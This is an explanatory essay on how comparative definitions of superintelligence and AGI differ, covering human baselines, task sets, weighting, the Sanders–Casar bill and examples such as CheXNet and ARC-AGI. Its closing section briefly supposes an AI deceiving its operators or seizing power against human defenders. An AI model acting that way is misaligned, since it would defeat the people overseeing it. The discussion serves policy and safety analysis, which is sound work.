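# Ambiguities in defining superintelligence by comparison with human performance

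## How superintelligence is defined by comparison with humans

Superintelligence is the usual name for artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human ability across a wide range of tasks. Philosophers have discussed the idea for decades. More recently, campaigners have asked governments to prohibit it, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the United States Congress to do so. Whether a ban covered a particular system would depend on how the law defined superintelligence, and the definitions now in use would draw the line in quite different places.

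A trained model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system is a trained model plus whatever its operators add, including instructions, search tools, the ability to run code, and computing time. The same model can do well or badly at a task depending on what they add.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. Superintelligence is usually ranked above AGI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), for example, describes AGI as AI that could equal human reasoning and superintelligence as AI that surpasses AGI. Some definitions don't follow this ordering.

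A comparative definition classifies an AI system by comparing its performance with that of humans. The best-known definitions of superintelligence are comparative, but a definition could use other criteria, such as the computing power used to train a system or the damage it could do.

### Five wordings, 1965 to 2026

The oldest definition comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He favoured building such a machine, and wrote in his opening sentence that the survival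 of man depends on doing so early.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word superintelligence with his 2014 book of that name, where he used it for an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all domains of interest". His earlier wording specified the best humans. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper from the late 1990s, required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from original science to good judgement and dealing with other people. In 2009, answering the annual question of the website Edge, Bostrom again measured machines against "the best human brains". The 2014 definition refers only to "humans". Bostrom probably did not mean to lower the standard, since an intellect far enough above people in general would also be above the best of them, but the 2014 sentence alone does not make this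 clear.

In April 2018, OpenAI published a Charter (covered in The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, 2018) that commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Although this is a definition of AGI, not superintelligence, it relies on the same sort of comparison with humans, and its wording was later used in a commercial contract and a lawsuit. OpenAI has not kept to this definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work or its value. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company's 2026 Principles give AGI less prominence than the Charter did.

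The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 petition from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, opens with a paragraph of context describing companies that aim to build superintelligence able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The call that follows does not define superintelligence. It asks for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in.

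The institute's press release for the launch sets a lower bar. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, wrote of AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks" (the online copy is dated March 2026). This drops "significantly" and replaces "essentially all" with "most". In the same release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio expects that AI could surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks" within a few years, which would satisfy neither version, because both require outperforming all humans. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reproduced the call without its context paragraph, as did the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) in the preamble to a draft bill on data centres that March.

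*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that accompanied Sanders and Casar's announcement of their bill on 3 September 2026, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. The bill would ban systems that meet either definition. The first covers a system if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it so that they would. The second, which involves no comparison with humans, covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

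The descriptions of the bill also differ on whether a system must surpass humans or only match them. The press release of the same day, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The sponsors gave the bill first to the Associated Press, where Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported the test as whether a system "exceeds human cognitive ability". A system exactly level with people would be banned under the summary's wording but not under the press release's.

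Roll Call classes a system that matches humans as AGI, so the ban on superintelligence described in the summary would also cover AGI. OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform humans, which on this point is a stricter requirement than the summary sets for superintelligence, so the labels are a poor guide to how demanding a definition is.

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced also goes beyond the summary's two tests. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points to a list of six "precursor" traits, any one of which would make a system unlawful. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. People disagree about whether the bill's tests already cover systems on sale in 2026.

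These five definitions show how much the wording can vary. There are other comparative definitions, including one that Google DeepMind published in June 2026.

### What the authors wanted the words for

Good and Bostrom were making philosophical arguments about what would follow if machines far surpassed humans. Neither was trying to classify new systems as laboratories produced them. Their arguments need only a case in which nobody doubts that machines have surpassed us, and the words "far" and "greatly" limit the definitions to such cases. Good did not need an exact boundary for his conclusion, because any machine that meets his definition is better than human engineers at engineering.

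A rough definition of AGI is enough for most of OpenAI's Charter, where AGI is a goal and OpenAI itself decides when it has reached it. One clause needs a more precise definition. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Applying the clause therefore requires someone to estimate a project's chance of building a system that meets OpenAI's eleven-word definition of AGI.

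Loose wording is an advantage in a petition, whose purpose is to show how many people object. The Future of Life Institute counts 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The quotations Hardin collected suggest that they did not all understand the statement in the same way. The actor Stephen Fry thought superintelligence would "by definition" be a power beyond our understanding and control, though neither of the institute's two versions mentions control. Another actor, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, took the companies' talk of superintelligence to mean products that imitate humans, groom children and make money from advertising. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought the statement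 asked only for adequate safety measures, not for a ban in the usual sense.

Sanders and Casar propose a criminal ban, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what they call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. According to Schlangen's account in Reason, the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress. If it did, an engineer would want to know before training a model whether it would count as superintelligence, and the terms "significantly outperform" and "a broad range" would not help much.

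*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, separates three reasons for defining AI: to build it, to study it and to regulate it. A definition that works for building or studying AI can cause problems in a statute, where it fixes the scope of the law and the powers of the agency that enforces it. Courts in many jurisdictions also interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from the meaning experts intended. Lawmakers still seem drawn to comparisons with humans. The review cites work by Krafft and colleagues, who found that policymakers more often define AI by human-like performance, while AI researchers more often define it by its technical functions.

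The review also warns that precision alone is not enough. It uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal category is a poor proxy for what lawmakers care about, or becomes one as the technology changes. In the 1990s, US export controls set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. That threshold was precise, but officials had to update it six times within a decade as chips improved, and the controls grew less effective at keeping computing power from American adversaries.

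### The form the wordings share

For all their differences, the comparative wordings fit one pattern. A system meets the definition if the weighted share of tasks on which it beats the baseline by at least the margin, under stated resource conditions, reaches the required share. In symbols:

Σ w(t) × win(t) ≥ q

The sum runs over every task t in the task set. Each task has a weight w(t), and the weights add up to 1. The function win(t) equals 1 if the system beats the baseline at that task by at least the margin, and 0 otherwise; q is the required share. Deciding whether a system meets this definition requires specifying six things first.

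- The baseline is the person or group whose performance the AI must match or exceed. It could be a typical adult, a trained professional or the best person in the world.
- The task set is the collection of tasks over which the AI and the baseline compete.
- The weighting is the rule for how much each task counts towards the total, for example equally or by the wages that people earn for it.
- The required share is the part of the task set on which the AI must win. Words such as "all", "essentially all" and "most" express it.
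- The margin is how much better than the baseline the AI must be for a win to count. Where a match is enough, the margin is zero and a tie counts as a win.
- The resource conditions are the time, money, tools, attempts and number of copies that the AI and the humans may use.

Whether a system meets a definition of superintelligence can depend on how the tasks are weighted as well as on the share it must win. Suppose a system outperforms humans on eight of ten tasks. If the tasks are weighted equally, its share is 80%, which is enough for "most" and presumably short of "essentially all". If they are weighted by wages instead, and the two tasks it loses account for 60% of all the wages, its share falls to 40% and it no longer meets even the "most" threshold, although its scores haven't changed. The weights are irrelevant only when the system must win at every task, because a single loss then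 disqualifies it, however little that task weighs.

The phrases "at most" and "on essentially all" are most naturally read as counting the tasks at which a system beats humans, rather than averaging its scores. The difference matters for systems that are far above humans at some tasks and below them at others, which researchers often call "jagged". A millionfold lead at arithmetic counts as one win and cannot make up for a loss at another task. This unevenness is an old observation. Good gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and humans the advantage in imagination. OpenAI's looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans", fits uneven systems badly because it could mean either winning at most tasks or scoring higher on some overall measure, and an uneven system might pass one test and fail the other.

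The table sets the five wordings against the six blanks. For the bill it covers only the comparative test in the sponsors' summary.

| Wording | Baseline | Task set | Weighting | Required share | Margin | Resource conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, 1965 | "any man however clever" | "intellectual activities", no list | makes no difference | "all" | "far surpass", no figure | open |
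| Bostrom, 2014 | "humans", open which | "domains of interest", open to whom | open | "virtually all" | "greatly exceeds", no figure | open |
| OpenAI, 2018 | "humans", open which | "economically valuable work", no list | open | "most" | "outperform", so any lead | AI must be "highly autonomous"; otherwise open |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | "all humans" | "cognitive tasks", no list | open | "essentially all" | "significantly", no figure | open |
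| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | "human", open which | cognitive "domains or tasks", no list | open | "a broad range" | zero, a match is enough | AI counts as it would be after easy modification; otherwise open |

None of the five definitions has a rule for weighting, and only Good's doesn't need one. They also don't specify how long the humans may take, how much they may cost or which tools they may use. The few references to resources concern only the machine, and they are ambiguous too. For example, if a week of further training would bring a model to human level, a prosecutor could call that easy modification, while the developer could call it building a new model.

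### Vagueness and ambiguity

A term is vague when it has clear cases at both ends and no sharp boundary between them. The phrase "a broad range" is vague in this sense because a system that matches people at two tasks does not cover a broad range, and one that matches them at ten thousand tasks of every sort does, but breadth does not begin at any particular number. Lawmakers deal with vagueness by picking a somewhat arbitrary figure, as they do for speed limits and the age of majority.

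A term is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings, each of which may be precise. To "outperform all humans" can mean to outperform each individual human or to outperform humanity working together. A system might write better software than any living programmer, but worse software than ten thousand programmers organised as a company. It would then outperform all humans at this task in the first sense but not the second, and it need not be a borderline case in either.

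"All humans on 95% of cognitive tasks" is just as ambiguous as "all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", because "all humans" can mean either every individual or humanity as a whole. Somebody has to choose a meaning, and the choice has large consequences. Some people who write about AI risk mainly fear a system that could outthink humanity as a whole, and think one that merely beats every individual might be manageable. Others call both superintelligence. Two honest inspectors using a vague definition will disagree only about systems near the line, but if the definition is ambiguous, they can disagree about a system that both consider far from the line.

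## Which humans are the baseline

The word "humans" in a definition of superintelligence can refer to different baselines. From lowest to highest, the usual candidates are the median adult, the well-educated adult, the median practitioner of a skill, the top practitioner, the best living individual, a large organisation of experts, and humanity as a whole. Neighbouring candidates can differ greatly in ability. For example, even a mediocre radiologist is far better at reading chest X-rays than a well-educated adult without medical training.

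### The median adult and the educated adult

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and helped coin the term AGI, uses one of the lowest baselines. Marcus quotes him in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* as requiring "better than typical human performance" on nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do.

Legg's definition covers only tasks that people can typically do, and this limit matters as much as the word "typical". If fewer than half of adults can do a task at all, the median score on it is zero, so a program that writes clumsy code outperforms the median adult at programming. Legg's wording excludes such cases because most people cannot program. OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" has no such limit, so someone who read "humans" in that definition as the median adult would conclude that an AI outperforms humans in every skilled profession where it is any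 use at all.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objects that Legg has quietly changed the standard the two of them discussed in public a year earlier. Legg also uses a higher standard, however. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, he calls a system that can do what most people typically do "minimal AGI", and reserves "full AGI" for one that covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so his forecast for "AGI" shifts by that much depending on whether the baseline is a typical person or an exceptional one.

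The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* makes a decent argument for the low baseline. People are our standard examples of general intelligence, and perhaps nobody has world-class ability in everything, so a definition that requires such ability excludes the cases that gave us the concept. This argument works for AGI but not for superintelligence, since nobody expects an ordinary person to be superintelligent. However, under the Sanders and Casar summary, a system only has to match humans to count as superintelligent. If "human" there means the median adult, their ban on superintelligence would begin at roughly Legg's minimal AGI.

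A slightly higher baseline is the educated adult. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", though it is unclear how much education "well-educated" implies. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) more exactly propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They chose this cut-off because real-world work draws on knowledge that people usually gain through schooling and finish acquiring as adults.

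Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing people and AI systems on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each. The "median human" in such a comparison can be a composite whom hardly anyone resembles. A system above the median on all ten faculties would be unlike most people. If the faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 (two multiplied by itself ten times) would be above the median on every one. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true figure is higher, but most people are still below the median on at least one faculty.

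### Percentiles of skilled adults

The best-known attempt to name the baseline exactly is a scheme from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade systems by how many people they outperform:

| Level | Performance required |
| --- | --- |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
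| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5, Superhuman | better than 100% of humans |

A narrow system, such as a chess program, gets a level for its one task. A general system gets the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, and one at level 5 is an artificial superintelligence. In the House of Lords' *Superintelligent AI Debate* in January 2026, the crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko said that the scheme contained the best definition of superintelligent AI, which he summarised as AI that outperforms all human beings.

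Morris and colleagues define levels 2 to 4 by comparison with "skilled" adults, meaning adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, they would compare a system only with people who are literate and fluent in the language. This restriction changes the percentiles a great deal, and by different amounts for different tasks.

Suppose that a share s of adults have a skill, and that all of them are better at it than everyone who lacks it. A system at percentile p of the skilled, written as a fraction, then outperforms this fraction of all adults:

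1 − s(1 − p)

A system at the median of skilled adults, which the scheme labels Competent, outperforms 99.5% of all adults if one in a hundred has the skill, but only 60% if four in five have it, as might be true of writing in a country's main language. The standard for "skilled" also varies by task. Nearly anyone who can write a decent email counts as a skilled writer of English, so the 90th percentile is a good amateur, whereas reading X-rays skillfully takes years of training, so the 90th percentile there is an excellent specialist. The scheme also doesn't specify whether skilled X-ray readers are all doctors, all radiologists or only chest radiologists, and each narrower group sets a higher standard.

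"Levels of AGI" switches between two baselines, skilled adults and people in general. It rates DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But most people can't draw well. If one adult in ten counts as skilled, a program could draw better than the other nine and still be worse than every skilled adult. DALL-E 2 may have deserved the rating, but drawing better than most people doesn't justify it.

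*From AGI to ASI*, a later Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), similarly defines AGI as median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with the Competent level, which is the median of *skilled* adults. Legg co-wrote both papers. The two standards are close for everyday tasks but far apart for radiology.

Other people's definitions are also hard to place on the scale. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's Charter, which requires systems that "outperform humans", to the Exceptional level, the 99th percentile. That reading is sensible if AI is meant to replace workers in most jobs, but the Charter supports the 50th percentile equally well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grades competing definitions of AGI against a list of criteria, and gives the scale only partial credit on one criterion because how percentiles map to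 levels needs further specification.

The problem with "skilled" disappears at the top level, since a system that outperforms all humans also outperforms all skilled ones. But it is still unclear what counts as outperforming the best humans. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, but Morris and colleagues rate it Exceptional and reserve Superhuman for later programs such as Stockfish. They evidently didn't consider one match against one champion enough, which seems right, although their table has no rule about how many wins would be. It is also difficult to find the best humans at most tasks and persuade them to take a test.

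### One X-ray program, several verdicts

Whether a system counts as superhuman can depend on which humans it is compared with. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) compared a neural network of the same name, trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, with four practising radiologists at Stanford on 420 images. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are really pneumonia with the share of pneumonia cases that are flagged. The network scored 0.435, which was above the radiologists' average of 0.387 but below the highest of their individual scores (0.442, 0.383, 0.365 and 0.356).

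The same five scores support four correct verdicts on CheXNet, depending on the human baseline. CheXNet easily outperforms the median adult, who doesn't know what to look for. It also outperforms the average of the four radiologists by a statistically significant margin, which is the basis for the abstract's claim that the network performs "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". It beats three of these four skilled people, which places it at the 75th percentile and makes it Competent but not Expert on the Levels of AGI scheme. It scores 0.007 below the best radiologist.

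The CheXNet study is too small to support some of these baselines. With only four radiologists, percentiles move in steps of 25, so the sample can't show where the 90th lies. The gap between CheXNet's score (95% confidence interval 0.387 to 0.481) and the top radiologist's (0.390 to 0.492) is also much smaller than the uncertainty in either. In their own proposal, Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to equal the highest scorer in the sample, and noted that it is hard to put error bars on a maximum. Adding one unusual person to the sample can change the maximum sharply but barely moves the median.

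Rajpurkar and colleagues also had no independent record of which patients had pneumonia. They scored each reader, human or machine, by agreement with the other four. A radiologist who spotted a real case that everyone else missed would have lost marks. When experts supply the reference answers, a score can show that a system agrees with them, but a system more accurate than all of them would score lower than one that copied their consensus. Any definition that requires AI to outperform the best humans needs tasks where the right answer can be established without relying on expert judgment, as in chess, where the rules determine who wins.

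### All humans, one at a time or task by task

The Future of Life Institute's press release describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms "all humans at most cognitive tasks". Suppose there are only three tasks and three people, each a specialist, and an AI that scores 80 on every task.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | AI wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 80 | 80 | 80 | |
| Ana | 95 | 40 | 40 | 2 of 3 |
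| Ben | 40 | 95 | 40 | 2 of 3 |
| Chloe | 40 | 40 | 95 | 2 of 3 |
| Best human on each task | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 of 3 |

The phrase "outperforms all humans at most tasks" can be read in two ways. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are the only humans, and each beats an AI at a different one of three tasks but loses to it at the other two. If the phrase means that the AI outperforms each person at most tasks, the AI is superintelligent. If it means that at most tasks the AI outperforms everyone, the AI is far from superintelligent, because for each task, someone does better than the AI. Both readings are good English, and further testing would not help to choose between them.

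They differ in the order of "every person" and "most tasks". Using the weights w(t) and the required share q from the general pattern, and writing A(t) for the AI's score on task t and h(t) for person h's score, the person-by-person reading is:

for every person h: Σ w(t) × [A(t) > h(t)] ≥ q

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The task-by-task reading replaces h(t) with the highest score that anybody gets:

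Σ w(t) × [A(t) > max h(t)] ≥ q

The best-per-task baseline compares the AI with the best human at each task. It is always at least as demanding as comparing the AI with each person separately, because an AI that beats the best human at a task also beats everyone else at it. The two readings agree when the AI must win at *all* tasks, since beating each person at everything includes beating the best person at each task. Good's 1965 definition requires "all the intellectual activities of any man", so both readings give the same result. They began to differ when later authors weakened "all" to "most", presumably to make the definition more reasonable.

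An AI can outperform every person on "essentially all" tasks without outperforming the best human on any of them. For example, if a hundred specialists each score 95 on a different one of a hundred tasks and 40 on the rest, an AI that scores 80 on every task beats each specialist on 99% of the tasks, which surely counts as essentially all. Yet on every task, the best human still scores higher than the AI. The gap between the two standards widens as people specialise more, and human societies organise most difficult work through specialisation.

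The person-by-person test depends on the most versatile people. Someone who scored 85 on two of the three tasks would beat the AI in the table without being the best at anything. The task-by-task test depends entirely on specialists. Morris and colleagues clearly mean this second test, because they first compare a system with people on a single task and then count the tasks. They add that a superintelligence could do a wide range of tasks "at a level that no human can match". The institute's petition could mean either test.

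ARC Prize, which publishes puzzle tests on which AI has tended to do worse than people, has used both kinds of baseline. For its ARC-AGI-2 test, it lists a human panel at 100%. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an average of nine or ten people attempted each of 120 puzzles and about 4.8 of them solved it, which puts the average person at 53% or lower. The post's title is true if the baseline is the average person. An AI that scored 70% would have been well ahead of the average participant but well behind the panel.

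ARC Prize changed the human baseline for its ARC-AGI-3 test in the middle of a competition. The test measures how many actions a player needs to work out an unfamiliar game. The baseline was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a move to the median player on each level of a game, so that a single unusually efficient run would no longer set the standard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported that this model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels and had surpassed the human baseline. It had surpassed the new baseline, but this result doesn't show how it compares with the second-best player. ARC Prize had a good reason for the change, since luck affects the best runs most.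 A regulator might change a baseline for equally good reasons, but doing so would change which systems were legal.

### Organisations and humanity as a whole

The best-per-task baseline compares an AI with the best individual at each task but excludes groups of people working together, so an AI that outperforms every individual programmer may still do worse than a software company.

Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform large collectives of human experts, not just individuals, on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Theba​seline is the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". For a task like writing a poem, where ten thousand collaborators would be a hindrance, the best poet can stand in for the group.

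Genewein and colleagues set a high bar partly because it is unclear what counts as one AI. Operators can run millions of copies of a single model at once, so a comparison between "an AI" and "a human" may really compare many copies with one person. A high bar avoids the question, because a system that outperforms a large organisation also outperforms its members. But it leaves a middle category without a name. Genewein and colleagues concede that a system at expert level, but not above, across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, between their definitions of AGI and ASI (artificial superintelligence). Many people would be surprised that a system equal to a leading surgeon, barrister and physicist at once did not yet count as superintelligent.

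An even higher baseline is humanity as a whole. The campaign site Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes superintelligence as capable of intellectual feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can perform. It likens AGI to ten of the most competent people you know of combined into one, which is a baseline of only a few people.

"Humanity" is also ambiguous. It could mean everything people have achieved so far, or what eight billion people could achieve if they stopped all other work and cooperated. AI systems have already surpassed the first baseline on particular problems. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system's proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a question about the limits of quantum computers that had been open for years. The AI outperformed humanity's record on that one task, as anyone who solves an open problem does. The second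 baseline is an effort that has never taken place, so there is no data on it.

### The humans' tools, and why the baseline rises

The baseline also depends on whether people work unaided, with ordinary computers and search engines, or with AI. The right choice is not obvious even for simple tests. Burnell and colleagues say that participants should at least have the same tools as the AI system, but they note that psychologists usually take tools away from people to isolate an ability. If a system may search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its searching rather than its memory, and the same is true for people who may search. Burnell and colleagues also say that crediting a model with the abilities of the software around it is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

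Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans may use AI, and suggest that it may depend on the task. Their example is a self-driving car. To decide whether one is safe enough, it is better to compare it with a driver who has the assistance systems that people actually use. A comparison with a driver in a car without any modern safety technology isn't very informative, because hardly anyone would be choosing between that car and a self-driving one.

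Comparing a system with people who use current AI tools is plainly right for a single purchasing decision, but in a permanent definition it means that a system can stop being superintelligent without changing. Suppose unaided accountants score 60 on some task, accountants with 2024 AI tools score 70, and accountants with 2026 tools score 85. A system that scores 80 outperforms unaided accountants in both years, but it outperforms AI-assisted accountants only in 2024. Each new release raises the standard for the next one, so a product could be superintelligent in the spring but not by the autumn because competitors' tools had made their users more productive.

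If the humans may also use the system under test, the system can at most tie with them. They could always submit its answer unchanged, so a sensible team would do at least as well as the system alone.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the human baseline in their own definitions shifts, because people become more capable as technology and education improve. In the extreme case, people could reach superintelligent performance on any task by building a superintelligence and asking it to do the task. They call this "clearly against the spirit" of their terminology, so they limit the humans to the technology and cultural artefacts of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work with these resources on a single problem for ten years. It must also be faster, by a factor of about ten or more. They compare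 such a group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.

Twenty thousand experts working for ten years would put 200,000 years of skilled work into one problem. They would have laptops, the web and every textbook published by 2010, but no modern language models, and they could not build a superintelligence first. Fixing the date stops the baseline from rising, but the baseline is still hard to measure. For most problems nobody has ever assembled such a group, and each year it becomes harder to find experts who can work as though it were 2010. Defining the group as "well-coordinated" also leaves out the internal politics and poor communication that hold back real organisations.

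Genewein and colleagues present this as an informal characterisation to support a discussion of how AI might develop, and it is good enough for that. But Genewein writes in a follow-up essay, *What comes after AGI?* (2026), that the period beyond AGI is becoming a matter of empirical research and governance. If so, people who write rules are likely to borrow the definition, as Lord Tarassenko did with the levels.

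### When adding humans no longer helps

Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition, which they call "human obsolescence", that does not require choosing a date for the human baseline. Under this definition, a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as together with a large group of humans. However good people become with AI's help, the definition tests only whether they still add anything to the system's performance.

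They rejected it for two reasons. It sets a higher bar than the 2010 baseline, and potentially a much higher one if people can use AI to keep contributing far into the range that would otherwise count as superintelligence. It also encourages the mistaken belief that people would be obsolete once they had no thinking left to contribute, when someone would still have to direct the system towards results that humans find useful and worthwhile.

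A third difficulty comes from experiments on how people and AI work together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. People working with AI did considerably better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

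This average combines two opposite patterns. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, adding a person made the result worse (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with help from an AI that was 73% accurate by itself. In the same format, with an equally accurate AI, people identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. People made the final decision in over 95% of the human–AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, and they suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

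Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but a newer analysis found similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI, which produces text and images, and obtained 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few researchers test the AI by itself. Results vary a lot between experiments, and the human checks on the agents' work were small. Studies in which the people and the AI handled different parts of a task tended to have better outcomes, although this is a correlation and the experiments differed in other ways.

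Real teams fall short of the sensible team that hands in the AI's answer whenever it is better. An AI can therefore outperform AI-assisted humans if the definition means people as they actually behave. The result would then depend heavily on how well the inspectors organised the human side, since a badly designed collaboration is easier to beat. The obsolescence test would also be too easy to pass if inspectors ran it with ordinary teams. Adding people did not help the hotel-review program, but nobody thinks it was superintelligent, even at hotel reviews. It was only better than people who did little better than chance. Genewein and colleagues would exclude it anyway because they require general intelligence, but a general system could pass on task after task for the same bad reason. The test is meaningful only with the best possible human contribution, and short laboratory experiments provide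 little evidence of what tens of thousands of well-organised experts might add.

### What each baseline is good for, and where danger begins

No single baseline is correct for every purpose. Comparing a system with the median or educated adult helps find gaps in its abilities. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is below the median on any of their ten faculties to struggle in at least some real-world situations, so this comparison is useful when deciding whether to give it a job that needs common sense. Practitioners are the right comparison for predicting effects on jobs, because employers hire people who can already do the work. Morris and colleagues connect the Expert level, the 90th percentile, with widespread job displacement.

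The best individual is the relevant baseline for supervision, because anyone who can do a task better than the AI can check its work by redoing it. Once nobody can, checking needs another method. Organisations matter more for questions of power, because a hostile system, or a hostile group controlling one, would have to overcome governments and companies. They also matter for Good's intelligence explosion, because large laboratories design today's AI systems, and a machine that outperforms each individual engineer may still not outperform a whole laboratory.

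Campaigners and legislators mostly want to know when AI becomes dangerous, and there may be no human level at which that happens. Human abilities are the product of evolution and schooling, and there is no reason why they should match the ability needed to take down a power grid. Morris and colleagues place most concerns about existential risk at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, because a system better than its operators at many things might deceive them. But they also warn that the order in which a system gains its skills may matter for safety, for example if it gains strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. A system could be worse than the median adult at most tasks and still help someone make a weapon. A system somewhat better than every expert might be manageable if its owners ran only a few copies, watched them closely and kept them away from anything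 important. Whether a system can do great harm depends on its access, the number of copies and the quality of everyone's defences, as well as on its ability.

The comparison with humans is still relevant to danger, because whether a system could seize power depends on how able it is relative to its opponents. Those opponents would be the humans of the time, equipped with whatever AI they had. For this purpose, the right baseline is the rising one, which Genewein and colleagues took care to prevent. A system could surpass any organisation of 2010 and still lose to the defenders of 2030. It could also win despite falling short of the 2010 standard, if it was good at the few things that mattered and nobody was expecting it.

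## Which tasks count as cognitive or economically valuable

Even when people agree on which humans to compare an AI with, the AI can outperform them on one set of tasks and do worse on another. Most definitions refer either to "cognitive tasks", as the Future of Life Institute and Google do, or to "economically valuable work", as OpenAI's Charter does. These categories overlap, but neither contains the other. Solving a crossword is a cognitive task that hardly anyone gets paid for, and picking strawberries is paid work that few people would call cognitive. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare the companies' definitions and argue that the choice of wording affects what outsiders measure and which difficulties a company can postpone.

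### What makes a task cognitive

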